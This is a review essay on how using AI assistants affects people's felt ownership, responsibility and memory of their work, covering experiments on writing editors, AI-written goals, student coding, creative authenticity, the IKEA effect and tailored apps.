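After an hour of accepting, rewriting and moving sentences, the housing analyst may no longer remember which ones came from the chatbot. A *provenance record* shows where each piece of text came from. Carrera and colleagues describe a system by Hoque and colleagues that kept such a record. It increased writers' sense of agency and ownership by getting them to think about what the AI had contributed.

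A record might not help everyone in this way. It could reassure a writer who had done more than she thought, or prompt her to rewrite passages she had accepted too easily. But a writer who learned that 90% of her report came from a chatbot might feel less ownership than before. The record would still be useful, because it would show her which figures she had never touched.

Some text editors mark the AI's text only until the writer accepts it. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built an editor in which suggestions appear in grey, turn black when accepted, and then look the same as the writer's own words. They propose more lasting indicators for future tools, including faint highlighting and a running count of how much of the draft came from the AI.

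### Design patterns for preserving authorship

The editor was part of an experiment on how to help people keep more of their sense of ownership when they write with AI. The 176 participants wrote an email without help, a project proposal with a plain AI assistant, and a cover letter with "Emma", an assistant that the software presented as a style and tone coach. The assistants wrote only when asked, and at most one sentence at a time, but people still took about 30% of their final text from them.

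Ownership was 1.03 points lower on a seven-point scale for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Workload was about 0.9 points lower for both. The proposals were slightly worse in quality than the emails, and the cover letters did not differ reliably from them. So even people who asked for each suggestion, approved it and wrote most of the text themselves felt clearly less ownership.

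These numbers are hard to interpret because each assistant helped with a different kind of text. A cover letter is about its writer and may feel more personal than a proposal, whichever assistant helps. The slightly smaller loss with Emma could therefore come from the task. Some of the overall loss could also come from the task, because nobody wrote a proposal or cover letter without help and the comparison was with emails instead.

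Zhang and colleagues draw five design patterns from the editor. Their experiment tested some of these much better than others.

| Pattern | In the editor | Evidence from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Help on request | The AI writes only after a click | None on its own, because everyone had it |
| Short suggestions | One sentence at most | None on its own, because everyone had it |
| Matching the writer's voice | Suggestions follow a sample of the writer's prose | Ownership 0.43 points higher in a randomly assigned group |
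| A coach instead of an author | "Emma" helps with style and tone | Unclear, because only the cover letter had it |
| Marking text at the moment of decision | Grey until accepted | None on its own, because everyone had it |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test each feature separately, and they draw on earlier research to support the patterns. Joshi and Vogel cite two experiments relevant to these patterns. Dhillon and colleagues found that paragraph-long AI suggestions lowered people's sense of ownership more than single-sentence suggestions did. Lehmann and colleagues found that people felt more ownership when they inserted suggestions themselves than when the system inserted them.

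### What a single ownership score hides

These studies all report on "ownership", but they asked people different questions. Draxler and colleagues asked whom the text *should* belong to, which is as much about what is right as about what people feel. Joshi and Vogel averaged four ratings, including responsibility and emotional connection. Lou and colleagues asked who had contributed most. In *A Paradigm for Creative Ownership*, Polimetla, Gero and Glassman compared ten papers on AI and creative work and found that some confused ownership with related ideas such as control or originality, while others left participants to define the word.

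They propose nine dimensions of creative ownership instead, which they took from research in psychology, philosophy and human–computer interaction.

| Person | Process | System |
|---|---|---|
| **Embodiment:** the work reflects the maker's values and identity | **Control:** the maker decided how it turned out | **Production:** the maker worked on the object itself |
| **Occupancy:** the work stays on the maker's mind | **Intentionality:** the maker chose deliberately | **Abstraction:** the maker worked out the concept |
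| **Recognition:** other people credit the maker | **Effort:** the work was hard, physically or mentally | **Interdependence:** how far the maker worked without others |

*A Paradigm for Creative Ownership* (Polimetla and Gero, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the framework, gives examples of people who would rank high on one dimension and low on another. Someone who completes a paint-by-numbers kit makes the whole object by hand but decides almost nothing about it. An art patron supplies the vision and thinks about the work constantly, but an artist produces it and makes some of the decisions. A person who writes a detailed prompt resembles the patron. The painter and the patron might both rate their ownership as middling, for opposite reasons.

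Polimetla and colleagues tried the framework in interviews with 21 creative professionals. Each described one project that felt strongly like their own and one that did not, then rated both on the nine dimensions. Before they saw the framework, they talked mainly about embodiment, control and abstraction. Afterwards they found uses for all nine dimensions. Average ratings on every dimension were higher for the projects that felt like their own. Ratings of the other projects varied more, which suggests that people can lose the feeling of ownership in several ways.

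The interviews show that professionals can use these distinctions, but not that each dimension produces ownership. Participants chose the projects based on how much ownership they felt, and someone who loves a project may rate everything about it highly. Ownership could also be the cause of some dimensions rather than the result. For example, people may keep thinking about a work because it feels like theirs.

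Carrera and colleagues' interviews give a more direct reason to separate the dimensions, because different writers cared about different ones. Non-professional writers tended to feel that a text was theirs if the ideas were. Professionals cared more about the sentences, and one suggested counting the words a writer had kept unchanged from the AI. Others judged by effort, including a poet who said he would need to feel he had "sweated it out". The same assistant could therefore destroy one user's sense of ownership without affecting another's, and an average over both would show a moderate loss that neither had felt.

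Averaging the answers to several questions can mislead in the same way. Suppose the analyst rates her personal ownership of her report and her responsibility for it at 6 out of 7, but her personal connection and emotional connection to it at 2. Her average is 4, the same as that of a colleague who answers 4 to every question, although only the analyst feels strongly responsible for the report's contents.

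People's answers to the four questions were closely correlated in Joshi and Vogel's experiments, scoring between 0.92 and 0.96 on a common measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, which supports using the single score. But writing a story alone instead of giving an AI a three-word prompt would probably raise all four ratings at once, while subtler changes to an interface may not. In Lou and colleagues' study, anchored comments raised agreement with "I am the main contributor" by 1.7 points but felt control by only 0.6, and the difference in felt responsibility was not statistically significant (p = .069). Researchers studying whether ownership makes people check their work should at least report responsibility separately.

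### Whether added friction is worth its cost

Most of these remedies give the user back some of the work that the AI had taken over. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how much work they require, and moderate detail seems to bring most of the benefit. In Joshi and Vogel's first experiment, writing about 70 words instead of three raised ownership by 2 points and took no more time on average. Writing another 90 words doubled the time and added only 0.7 points.

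The feeling of ownership also depends on what the work consists of. A student who weighs a comment on a sentence is thinking about the essay, but someone who holds down a button is mostly waiting. The wait was about 46 seconds for the median prompt of 35 words. Of the 29 participants, 16 submitted exactly as many words as they had written when they first pressed the button. One participant said that having to work for the story in the slider version made her feel slightly more connected to it.

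If that reaction is common, some of the gain in ownership came from effort that contributed nothing to the story, and the slider worked like the egg. An experiment could test this by making some people move the slider for 40 seconds regardless of what they had written. If they felt more ownership without writing longer or better prompts, the technique would be producing a feeling of having contributed, which would be a reason for caution about overtrust.

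People may also prefer having the AI's help to feeling more ownership. In Li and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted lower pay in exchange for the AI's help, even though having the AI as main writer reduced their ownership. It is also uncertain whether longer prompts improve quality, since Joshi and Vogel's participants did not rate the resulting stories as reliably better. Joshi and Vogel suggest that techniques that encourage longer prompts may work best when users choose to turn them on, much as some people choose to lock themselves out of their phones.

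Feeling that the text is one's own is part of the point of writing a personal letter or a short story, and that may justify some extra effort. But the director who reads the analyst's report on rent arrears needs correct figures and has little interest in whether the analyst feels attached to the prose. Holding down a button for a minute would not help either of them. The analyst would use that minute better if a comment beside each figure the chatbot supplied reminded her to open the source and confirm the number.

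## What the feeling of ownership changes afterwards

A report is finished once the director has it, so the housing analyst may lose little if it doesn't feel like hers. But a personal goal achieves nothing until the person acts on it, so Chi and colleagues used goals to test whether people who feel less ownership of them also do less to pursue them later.

### Goals that a language model wrote

Chi and colleagues preregistered the predictions and methods for their experiment. In early 2026, 470 American adults who had not made New Year's resolutions wrote at least 100 words about their past year. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to write three goals from this reflection or to retype, word for word, three goals that the language model GPT-5.2 had written from it.

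The AI's goals were much better formed. A second language model scored every goal from 1 to 5 on whether it was specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date. The AI's goals averaged 4.69, compared with 3.70 for people's own goals (d = 2.26). Human raters who scored 90 of the goals also found a large gap. But people were less attached to the goals the AI wrote.

| Average rating (1–7) | Wrote their own goals | Received AI goals | d |
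|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| The goal reflects what I truly want | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| I feel capable of achieving it | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| It would be extremely challenging | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| I know what it requires | 6.07 | 6.18 | −0.15 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in the last row. People found the AI's goals less difficult but felt less capable of achieving them. Chi and colleagues had expected people to feel at least as capable, because clear goals usually seem more attainable.

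Two weeks later, 332 participants answered a second survey. Among those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had taken a concrete step towards at least two of their three goals, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. Participants who had written their own goals also remembered them more accurately, although the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines, which could have made them easier to remember.

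Authorship may not be the only reason for the large gap in action. The AI saw only a reflection on the past year, and the instructions for that reflection did not mention goals. Someone who described a hard year at work might have received a goal about changing jobs when she wanted to learn the piano. People who wrote their own goals could also choose something they were already doing, such as a daily walk, and then truthfully report having done it.

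The experiment therefore tested what happens when people let an AI both choose and word their goals. To isolate the effect of the wording, an experimenter could ask everyone to name three goals, then have an AI write them up for half of the participants.

### Why the mediation result doesn't prove cause

Using mediation analysis, Chi and colleagues estimated that greater ownership accounted for 32% of the effect on action. In their model, writing one's own goals multiplied the odds of acting by about 1.5 through greater ownership and by about 2.3 in other ways. The 1.5 figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 2.25, so ownership may have contributed almost nothing or a good deal.

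Participants rated their ownership before they could act, so their later actions cannot have caused those ratings. Chi and colleagues conclude that the causal direction is unambiguous. But they measured ownership rather than assigning it, so something else could have caused both the ownership and the action. An obvious candidate is how well the goal suited the person.

| | Average ownership (1–7) | People who act |
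|---|---|---|
| Goal suits the person | 6 | 35 of 50 |
| Goal doesn't suit the person | 2 | 10 of 50 |

Ownership predicts action very well in this invented example. But making the second group feel more ownership might not get more of them to act, because they would still have goals they did not want.

Ownership accounted for much more of the effect on people's motivation, between 84% and 108%. (A share can exceed 100% when the remaining effect runs in the opposite direction.) But participants answered all these questions in one session, and some of them were very similar. A person who disagrees that "these are *my* goals" will probably also disagree that the goals reflect what she truly wants.

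People with little general confidence in their abilities lost the most commitment. The estimated loss through lower ownership was 1.57 points for people one standard deviation below average in confidence and 1.01 points for people one standard deviation above it. Chi and colleagues argue that AI goal-setting is therefore most harmful to the people most likely to seek it. However, nobody in the experiment chose to use AI, and people who ask for help with a goal may feel differently about receiving it.

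They recommend that people write the first draft of a goal and the AI suggest revisions. They did not test this, and two earlier studies they describe suggest modest benefits. In one, chatbots that guided people through setting goals improved the goals but did not increase commitment. In the other, people with an AI career coach made more progress over two weeks than people with no support, but no more than people who answered matching questions in a written questionnaire.

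### Feeling responsible for the result

Someone may be held responsible for a text even when nobody has to act on it. In *Delegated Minds*, Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026) had 138 people complete a writing task either by hand or with a GPT-based assistant. People who used the assistant felt less control over the text, knew it less well, and felt that they had put less of themselves into it and that it fitted them less. They also felt less ownership of the text and less responsibility for it.

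The first three of these losses correspond to the three routes to ownership that Pierce and colleagues describe. Rose and colleagues also found that lower ownership fully mediated the drop in responsibility, although with 138 people they could have missed a modest direct effect. Common causes are also a problem here, because someone who barely read the text might, for that reason alone, feel neither ownership nor responsibility.

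Feeling less responsible can be a fair judgement about who did what. If the chatbot wrote most of the analyst's report, she did contribute less to it. But her director will still hold her fully accountable for the wrong figure, and the chatbot cannot take any of the blame for her. The danger is that she feels less obliged to check the report because she wrote less of it.

To find out whether people who feel less responsible also check less, an experimenter would need to record both how responsible people say they feel and how many errors they correct.

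### Code that students could not remember

People also remember less of what an AI produced for them. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed data from 55 computer science students who had 30 minutes to solve three C programming problems. Twenty-nine could use ChatGPT, and 26 could use Google with its AI features switched off. Afterwards, without seeing their code, they answered ten questions about what they had done, then answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

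| | ChatGPT | Google without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming problems | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code they considered their own | 45% | 81% |
| Psychological ownership (1–5) | 2.92 | 4.30 |
| Time spent on the problems | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |

The gap in recall was already there at the end of the session and did not measurably grow over the next two days, so ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less rather than forgotten faster. Straight after the session, 48% of them could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the other group.

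The students without AI also worked about 50% longer, so they may have remembered more only because they spent more time with the code. Bergh and colleagues did not adjust for time, because finishing sooner was one of ChatGPT's effects. Their results show the total effect of having ChatGPT available, but not whether students learn less in an hour with ChatGPT than in an hour without it.

The averages also combine two ways of working. Fifteen of the 29 ChatGPT users pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. The share of code that students considered their own varied widely within the ChatGPT group, as one would expect if some had written nearly all of it and others almost none. Many of the students who reported a low share may have been accurate.

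This experiment measured how using AI affected ownership, but did not test whether low ownership made students remember less. Remembering less could instead have lowered their sense of ownership, since Pierce and colleagues list close knowledge as one route to ownership. Doing less of the work could also have caused both. Whatever the cause, a student who cannot recall her code will have trouble explaining or repairing it, even though it earned a high mark.

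### Love and authenticity in creative work

People also do creative work partly to express who they are. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 651 people in three studies to think of one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. Participants then rated how authentic they had felt while making each work, for example whether they had felt as if they were wearing a "false-face".

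In the second study, of 250 people in Britain, authenticity averaged 6.21 out of 7 for work made alone and 4.97 for work made with AI. People also felt that the AI-assisted work reflected less of who they were and contained less of their love (3.92 compared with 5.60). They reported more guilt, shame and disgust, but these ratings averaged below 2 out of 7.

The simplest explanation is that people value work less when they put less effort into it. Carson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how much effort people said each work had taken. The gaps in authenticity and love between works made with AI and works made alone remained, but the gaps in perceived quality and in how much people had created for the work's own sake disappeared. Works made with AI now seemed worth more money, the reverse of the unadjusted result.

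A drawback of this design is that participants had themselves decided when to use AI. They may have used it for a work flyer but not for a poem for a friend, in which case the flyer would contain less love whatever tool they used. In the second study, 59 people chose a craft, hobby or home-improvement project as the work they had made alone, but only 25 chose one as the work they had made with AI.

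Among the AI-assisted works, a larger role for the AI was only weakly associated with lower authenticity (a correlation of −0.13). Carson and colleagues suggest that any use of AI reduces authenticity. But we would also expect a weak correlation if people tend to use AI for projects that matter less to them.

Carson and colleagues proposed that people felt less authentic because the work contained less of their love. In a mediation analysis consistent with this idea, love accounted for about 55% of the gap in authenticity. In the third study, they tried to change love directly. Half the participants read a passage about the passion that goes into creative work and described the parts of their own unaided work that they had felt passionate about. The other half read that creating can be routine and described the parts they had not felt passionate about.

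The exercise did not reliably change love (5.97 compared with 5.64) or authenticity (6.19 compared with 6.10). Because love hardly changed, the study could not show whether changing it would affect authenticity. The mediation analysis was again significant, however, so such an analysis can support a causal explanation that the researchers have not managed to test. Ratings for work made alone were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for the passage about passion to raise them.

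### The IKEA effect

The studies so far concern people who feel too little ownership, but research on consumers shows what can happen when people feel a lot of it. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) gave that name to people's tendency to value a product more because they made it themselves.

In their first experiment, 52 students either assembled an IKEA storage box or inspected a ready-made one. Each then bid on the box, and the experimenters drew a random price. Students who had bid at least that much bought the box at the random price. This procedure encourages honest bids, because someone who bids too high may have to overpay and someone who bids too low may miss a good deal. Students who had assembled the box bid 78 cents on average, while those who had only inspected one bid 48 cents.

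In another experiment, people who had folded an origami frog or crane bid 23 cents for it, while other people bid 5 cents for the same objects and 27 cents for origami by skilled folders. Beginners valued their own work almost as highly as others valued expert work. They also seemed to expect others to value their work as they did. A further group of 14 students bid 19 cents on average for their own cranes and guessed that a typical student would bid 21 cents for them.

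Labour did not have this effect when people did not end up with a finished product. People who built a small Lego set bid 84 cents for it and 42 cents for their partner's set. People who built a set and then took it apart bid 43 cents for theirs and 29 cents for their partner's, a difference that could be due to chance. In the last experiment, people who assembled a whole IKEA box bid $1.46 for it, while those who had to stop two steps short bid $0.59. With only 39 participants and wide variation in the builders' bids, the size of this gap is uncertain.

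Norton and colleagues chose identical boxes and fixed Lego sets so that nobody could tailor the product to their own taste. They distinguish their finding from the "I designed it myself" effect, which Franke, Schreier and Kaiser reported in 2010. There, people valued T-shirts, watches and phone covers more when they had designed them, even after accounting for the better match with their taste. Norton and colleagues suggest that part of this extra value comes from showing the design to other people.

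### Whether prompting is enough labour

Prompting resembles designing more than assembling, because the user decides what to make and the AI makes it. It may therefore involve too little labour to produce the IKEA effect. But a chatbot almost always returns something finished, so users are rarely left with the incomplete result that removed the effect in Norton and colleagues' experiments.

Any test of overvaluation has to separate it from the value of getting a better or more suitable product. Suppose an average stranger would pay $2 for a poem written with ChatGPT, a reader with the prompter's exact tastes would pay $3, and the prompter would pay $3.50. Of the extra $1.50 the prompter would pay compared with the stranger, $1 is because the poem suits her tastes better and only 50 cents is because she made it.

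Some direct tests have found the IKEA effect with AI. *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI* (Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann, 2024) reports an online experiment with 174 people in Germany. Participants valued images more highly when the human had put more effort into creating them with the AI. This suggests that a one-line prompt produces a weaker IKEA effect than a long session of revising, much as Joshi and Vogel found for ownership.

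Earlier studies of AI-generated text failed to find an IKEA effect, but Nemeth and Czuprak (2025), in *The IKEA effect in human-AI collaboration*, found one in a randomised trial with ChatGPT. Participants in the IKEA group were willing to pay more for the text. They attribute this result to combining all the conditions known to produce the effect, which makes it hard to tell which of them mattered. The participants also produced texts that suited their preferences better, so the higher price may have been partly justified.

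The same participants were more satisfied with ChatGPT and would pay more for the application itself. Ownership of a text may therefore be linked to trust in the system that helped write it, although people can like a tool without believing its answers.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2024) used a competition to test how people view AI images they made themselves, in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*. The 432 participants either made an image with DALL-E 3, judged other people's images, or did both. Judges saw the image each maker submitted, along with the prompts and every other image the maker had generated. The makers of the ten highest-rated images would each win $25.

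People rated their own images more favourably for quality, creativity and effort, especially when the ratings decided who won money. The prize gave them a reason to exaggerate, so these ratings may not show what they really thought. Makers could also generate as many images as they liked and submit their favourite. Someone who picks her favourite of ten images will probably like it more than a stranger does, even if making it had no effect on her. Klusowski and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments on luck, where some people already favoured an option before they chose it.

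Although they favoured their own images, makers were less likely than judges to call themselves the authors. Lima and colleagues suggest the makers may have realised that authorship can bring blame as well as credit. Someone can overrate AI work without claiming to be its author, just as Draxler and colleagues' postcard writers could sign a text without feeling they owned it.

People sometimes prefer a version they put less work into. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers gave their opinion in a paragraph and then edited an AI's version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI's version in 63% of 4,503 cases. In about half of those cases, they said that it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Editing the AI's version may have made them somewhat attached to it.

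Together, these experiments suggest that prompting can lead people to value AI work more, particularly when they put real effort into it. They give much weaker evidence that people *over*value it, because most of the results could partly reflect taste, selection or money. None tested whether the effort made people think a text had fewer factual errors.

### Too little ownership and too much

If the analyst pastes in a draft after one prompt, she may feel little responsibility for it and be unable to say where a figure came from. If she spends an afternoon refining her prompts, she may know the report well but think it is better than it is. Both problems can affect the same report, for example if she is proud of the argument but doesn't feel responsible for the chatbot's figures.

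Whether a strong feeling of ownership misleads users depends partly on how well they can judge the result. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) notes that people can feel great ownership of something they could not have made alone, such as the illustrations for a graphic novel. They may still judge it well, just as an art critic can recognise a good painting without being able to paint one. Someone who cannot draw will usually notice that a character has six fingers, but someone who knows no statistics may not notice that a chatbot has used the wrong test, and could feel just as proud of the analysis.

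The same paper suggests testing whether people feel less ownership after seeing an expert's critique of the work. It would also be useful to test whether they accept the critique. Attachment is impairing owners' judgement if they dismiss valid criticism more often than other readers do, but it is helping them if they use the criticism to fix more errors.

Asking users to do more work, the usual remedy for low ownership, could make overvaluation worse. *Why it is Worth Making An Effort when Learning With GenAI* (Rogers, 2025) describes a study that suggests how to direct the extra effort. Twenty people made investment decisions on a simulated trading platform with two AI assistants. One recommended what to do, while the other asked users to write down their own reasoning and then commented on it.

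Participants found writing down their reasons burdensome, but they valued the effort, and the assistant that had them do it led to better outcomes. They also liked the assistant that made recommendations, because it gave them ideas they would not have had. An analyst who has to write down why she believes a figure puts effort into the report and also gives other people reasoning they can examine. An hour spent adjusting the tone might make her feel just as attached to the report without making the figure any easier to check.

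## Tailoring by the user and tailoring by the system

The housing analyst can set a chatbot's tone herself, or the chatbot can adapt its tone using what it has stored about her earlier reports. The two methods might produce identical drafts. If she still feels more control over the draft from her own settings, or feels that it is more hers, the difference must come from who did the tailoring. The main theory in this area predicts such a difference, but experiments only partly support it. In one from 2026, tailoring by the system seemed to increase feelings of ownership more than letting people make changes did.

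### The user as the source

Communication researchers call the person or thing that a message comes from its *source*, such as the editor of a newspaper's front page. S. Shyam Sundar's *agency model of customisation*, set out in the chapter *Self as source* (2008), holds that people who customise a website or app become a source of what they see on it, and that the resulting sense of agency makes them like the content more. On this model, when a system does the tailoring, the system is the source, even if the content fits the user just as well.

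Pierce and colleagues' theory of ownership supports the same conclusion. It holds that people come to feel something is theirs by controlling it, putting effort into it or getting to know it. Someone who customises a tool does all three to some degree. Personalisation by the system can suit her equally well without her doing any of them.

People may also like customising because the result expresses who they are, an explanation that Marathe and Sundar consider as an alternative to control. Their examples range from speed-dial numbers to decorative skins for phones. A skin doesn't change how the phone works, so any attachment it creates probably comes more from identity than from control. *Interactivity as self-expression* describes a field experiment with 141 people that included cosmetic customisation, functional customisation and blogging on a web portal. Letting users act as sources influenced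 their engagement and sense of agency.

People who choose their own settings usually also get settings they like, so a fair test of the theory has to separate the act of choosing from the quality of the result. Chen's *Tailoring Your AI Friend* used a *yoked* design to do this. Eighty-five people chose the name, gender and personality of a companion chatbot, and another 82 received chatbots that matched those choices, so both groups talked to the same range of chatbots. Being able to choose had positive indirect effects, through feelings such as control and identity, on how people saw the chatbot, how much they enjoyed the conversation and whether they wanted to use it again. But an indirect effect can exist even when the two groups barely differ overall, and the choosers may simply have got a personality they preferred.

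Feeling like a source could also make people less careful. In an experiment with 146 people, *When self is the source* found that those who felt this way strongly read persuasive messages on a customised interface less systematically but were more willing to follow the messages' advice. The paper attributes this effect to identity, based on a mediation analysis. If the same holds for chatbots, an analyst who has customised the interface might read the chatbot's drafts less closely.

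People may not need to use the controls. *Proactive vs. reactive personalization* (2019) reports an experiment in which 299 people used a film recommendation system. Some could customise its settings, some saw only cues suggesting customisation, and some had neither. The cues improved people's experience, even when the system made recommendations unprompted. This looks like the cue route in Sundar's theory, where noticing a feature is enough to change what people think.

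### Who wants to do the tailoring

Some people would rather leave the tailoring to the system. In the first of two studies described in *Privacy top concern as users customize, personalize online experiences*, confident users of technology ("power users") enjoyed a news site more when they could customise it. Less confident users enjoyed it most when the site chose stories based on what they had read in one previous session. They also rated the tailored stories as better journalism, but power users were not particularly impressed by them.

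The second study showed that these preferences depend on privacy. The site told some visitors that it "may use" their browsing information and others that it "will not use" it. Among visitors who were told "will not use", the pattern reversed, and power users were happy to let the site do the tailoring while the others preferred to do it themselves. Among those who were told "may use", power users wanted more control, while the others were careful about what they read and explored less.

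Power users therefore seem to want control partly to protect themselves from a system they distrust. This complicates the worry about overtrust, because the people who customise a chatbot most heavily might trust it least. A survey linking heavy customisation to either more or less trust in AI would not show that customising caused the difference.

### Tailoring that people don't notice

*The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) tested both kinds of tailoring in one preregistered experiment, in which 162 Americans talked to a companion chatbot for ten minutes. A third described an avatar in words, such as "a wise old owl wearing reading glasses", and an AI drew it. Another third picked one of seven ready-made animals, and the rest had no avatar. Separately, the chatbot either kept to one friendly style or secretly adapted its style to each person. Before each reply, the adaptive version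 counted small words, such as pronouns and articles, in the person's last five messages and turned the result into an instruction such as "adopt a casual, friendly tone".

Users rated the adaptive chatbot as less adaptive than the one with a fixed style (3.74 compared with 4.14 out of 5, d = 0.48). They also found it less personal and less satisfying. Brandt and Wang suggest that shifting style from turn to turn makes a chatbot seem incoherent, but they did not test this directly. The adaptation was also slight. On average, the adaptive chatbot matched users' style no better than the fixed one did, although its match held steady over the conversation while the fixed one's declined.

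People who designed an avatar reported more rapport than people who picked one (3.96 compared with 3.53 out of 5). Brandt and Wang attribute this to the act of creating. People with no avatar fell between the two groups and did not differ reliably from either. Designing an avatar may therefore build rapport, or picking an animal from a gallery may slightly reduce it, and the data fit both explanations about equally well. Rapport was the only one of seven outcomes on which the type of avatar made a significant difference.

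The more useful finding is the gap between how much the chatbot adapted and how much people thought it did. Personalisation that people don't recognise probably can't make them feel that the result is theirs, but it could still influence them in other ways, for example by making a recommendation easier to read.

### Apps made for one person

Generative AI makes the two kinds of tailoring harder to tell apart, because people can describe the software they want and have a model write it. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) asked whether such software feels like a person's own because the system uses what it knows about them or because they are free to change the result.

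The study recruited 300 people who wanted to walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. Sixty used a fixed habit-tracking app. The other 240, split into four groups, stated a goal, chose up to three techniques such as reminders or a log, and received an app that an AI wrote for them within a few minutes. They also answered three questions about what motivated them, what mattered to them and what their life was like. The AI was given these answers and told to build the app around them in only two of the groups, the personalised ones. One personalised group and one unpersonalised group could also request up to three revisions in plain language.

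Everyone who received a generated app had answered the same questions, so the effort of answering them cannot explain differences between the groups. The designs varied widely. One person's screen-time app was designed as a late-night radio request line, and another's as a record player whose sleeve filled up as the user reclaimed hours.

| Generated app | Ownership (1–5) | Felt personal (1–7) | Median minutes in the study |
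|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 2.88 | 4.49 | 19.8 |
| Revision only | 2.80 | 4.53 | 28.4 |
| Personalisation only | 3.49 | 5.34 | 21.2 |
| Both | 3.16 | 4.68 | 32.4 |

People whose app was personalised but could not be revised felt more ownership (d = 0.42) and more choice (d = 0.36) than a baseline group whose app had neither feature. People who could revise an unpersonalised app did not differ detectably from the baseline group on any of eleven outcomes. Among people who could revise their app, those with a personalised one reported ownership 0.36 points higher than those without, but they were not reliably above the baseline group.

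These comparisons were exploratory. Ahmed and colleagues' preregistered test compared the generated apps with the fixed one on six outcomes, including satisfaction and intention to work towards the goal, and found no significant differences. This does not show that the apps were equally good, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.5 standard deviations or more, and the largest it observed was 0.22. The fixed app had the highest average of the five apps for intention to pursue the goal and willingness to use the app in daily life, though not significantly so. People using it completed the study in a median of 8.4 minutes, which may have helped its ratings.

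The results for ownership and choice are also not corrected for the number of tests. Comparing three groups with the baseline on eleven outcomes makes 33 tests, and one or two would be expected to be significant by chance even if neither feature had any effect. A simple correction for the eleven outcomes would require a p-value below about 0.0045. Neither ownership (p = .022) nor choice (p = .032) would pass, but the finding that people found the personalised app more personal (p = .003) would. That shows they noticed the personalisation, unlike Brandt and Wang's participants.

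The finding about choice is weak evidence about control over the app. The three questions were about whether people felt they had some choice about doing the activity and whether they did it because they wanted to. Someone could agree with both and still feel that the AI made every design decision. Answers to the three questions were also not very consistent with one another. A separate scale, with statements such as "I was just an instrument in the hands of the AI system", comes closer to measuring a sense of agency, and the groups did not differ reliably on it.

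### Recognising oneself in the result

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that people feel ownership of an app when they recognise themselves in it, whether or not they worked on it. This would be a problem for the agency model, which ties ownership to what the user does. It would also add to Pierce and colleagues' account, in which ownership can come from the owner's intimate knowledge of the thing, because personalisation depends instead on how good the system's information about the owner is.

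Other experiments give this conclusion mixed support. Draxler and colleagues found no gain in ownership when a model imitated people's writing style, but Zhang and colleagues found that people felt more ownership when an AI's suggestions followed a sample of their writing. The gain in Zhang and colleagues' study was larger when the assistant appeared as a writing coach than when it offered generic suggestions. Personalisation may increase ownership only when people can notice it.

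Personalisation in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment was also close to customisation. Participants had described themselves in their own words minutes earlier, so they knew the app was based on their answers. One said that it felt "intentionally made for the reasons I gave". People who see their own answers in a design may feel that they shaped it, so control could still explain part of their sense of ownership.

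An experimenter could separate these explanations by building each participant an app from their own answers, but telling half of them that the app was based on information the system had gathered elsewhere. If recognition is enough, both groups should feel the same ownership. If people need to feel that they caused the result, those who believe their own answers shaped the app should feel more ownership.

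People felt only modest ownership of even the best-liked generated app, which scored 3.49, about half a point above the middle of the scale. In Chi and colleagues' experiment, people felt far less ownership of goals that an AI had drawn from their reflections than of goals they wrote themselves. The two results are compatible because the app experiment compared tailored AI work with untailored AI work, while Chi and colleagues compared tailored AI work with people's own. Tailoring may make AI work feel more like people's own, but still less so than work they did themselves.

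### Why revising may not have helped

The agency model predicts that people who can revise an app will feel more control and ownership, but revision in this experiment was unusual. One AI agent planned the original app, and another wrote the whole program from that plan. When a participant requested a change, the second agent started again from the same plan with the new request added. It did not receive the current version of the app or any earlier requests.

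Suppose the analyst's chatbot wrote a new report after each request. She asks for a shorter introduction and gets one, but other paragraphs she liked have also changed. She then asks for a table of arrears by district. The next report has the table, but the long introduction may be back because the chatbot no longer has her request to shorten it.

The user can cause changes under this arrangement but can't build on them, so she has little control over the final version. Participants who reported no extra ownership may have judged their position accurately. Revising was also slow, since writing an app took a median of 200 seconds the first time. Some participants complained that revisions hadn't done what they asked or had lost earlier choices, and one preferred the second version of the app to the last.

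Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their results are about rebuilding a whole app, not revision in general. Better editing might not be enough, though. Draxler and colleagues' participants could change words in a postcard without changing anything else, and that did not reliably increase ownership either. A useful next experiment would compare three versions of the same tool: one that allows no revisions, one that rebuilds everything, and one that changes only what the user asks for.

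People who revised more also rated their app lower.

| Revisions requested | Ownership (1–5) | Satisfaction (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.49 | 5.00 |
| Two | 3.08 | 4.81 |
| Three | 2.57 | 3.72 |

This does not show that revising reduces ownership, because participants decided how often to do it, and those who received a bad app had more reason to keep asking for revisions. Ahmed and colleagues favour this explanation in their results, noting that people's sense of agency did not fall with the number of revisions. Yet they later argue that the effort of putting requests into words outweighs the control that revising gives. People with both features did find the experience more mentally demanding than those with neither (3.58 compared with 2.95 out of 7), but only an experiment that assigned people different numbers of revisions could show whether the effort of revising reduces ownership.

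### What people customise chatbots for

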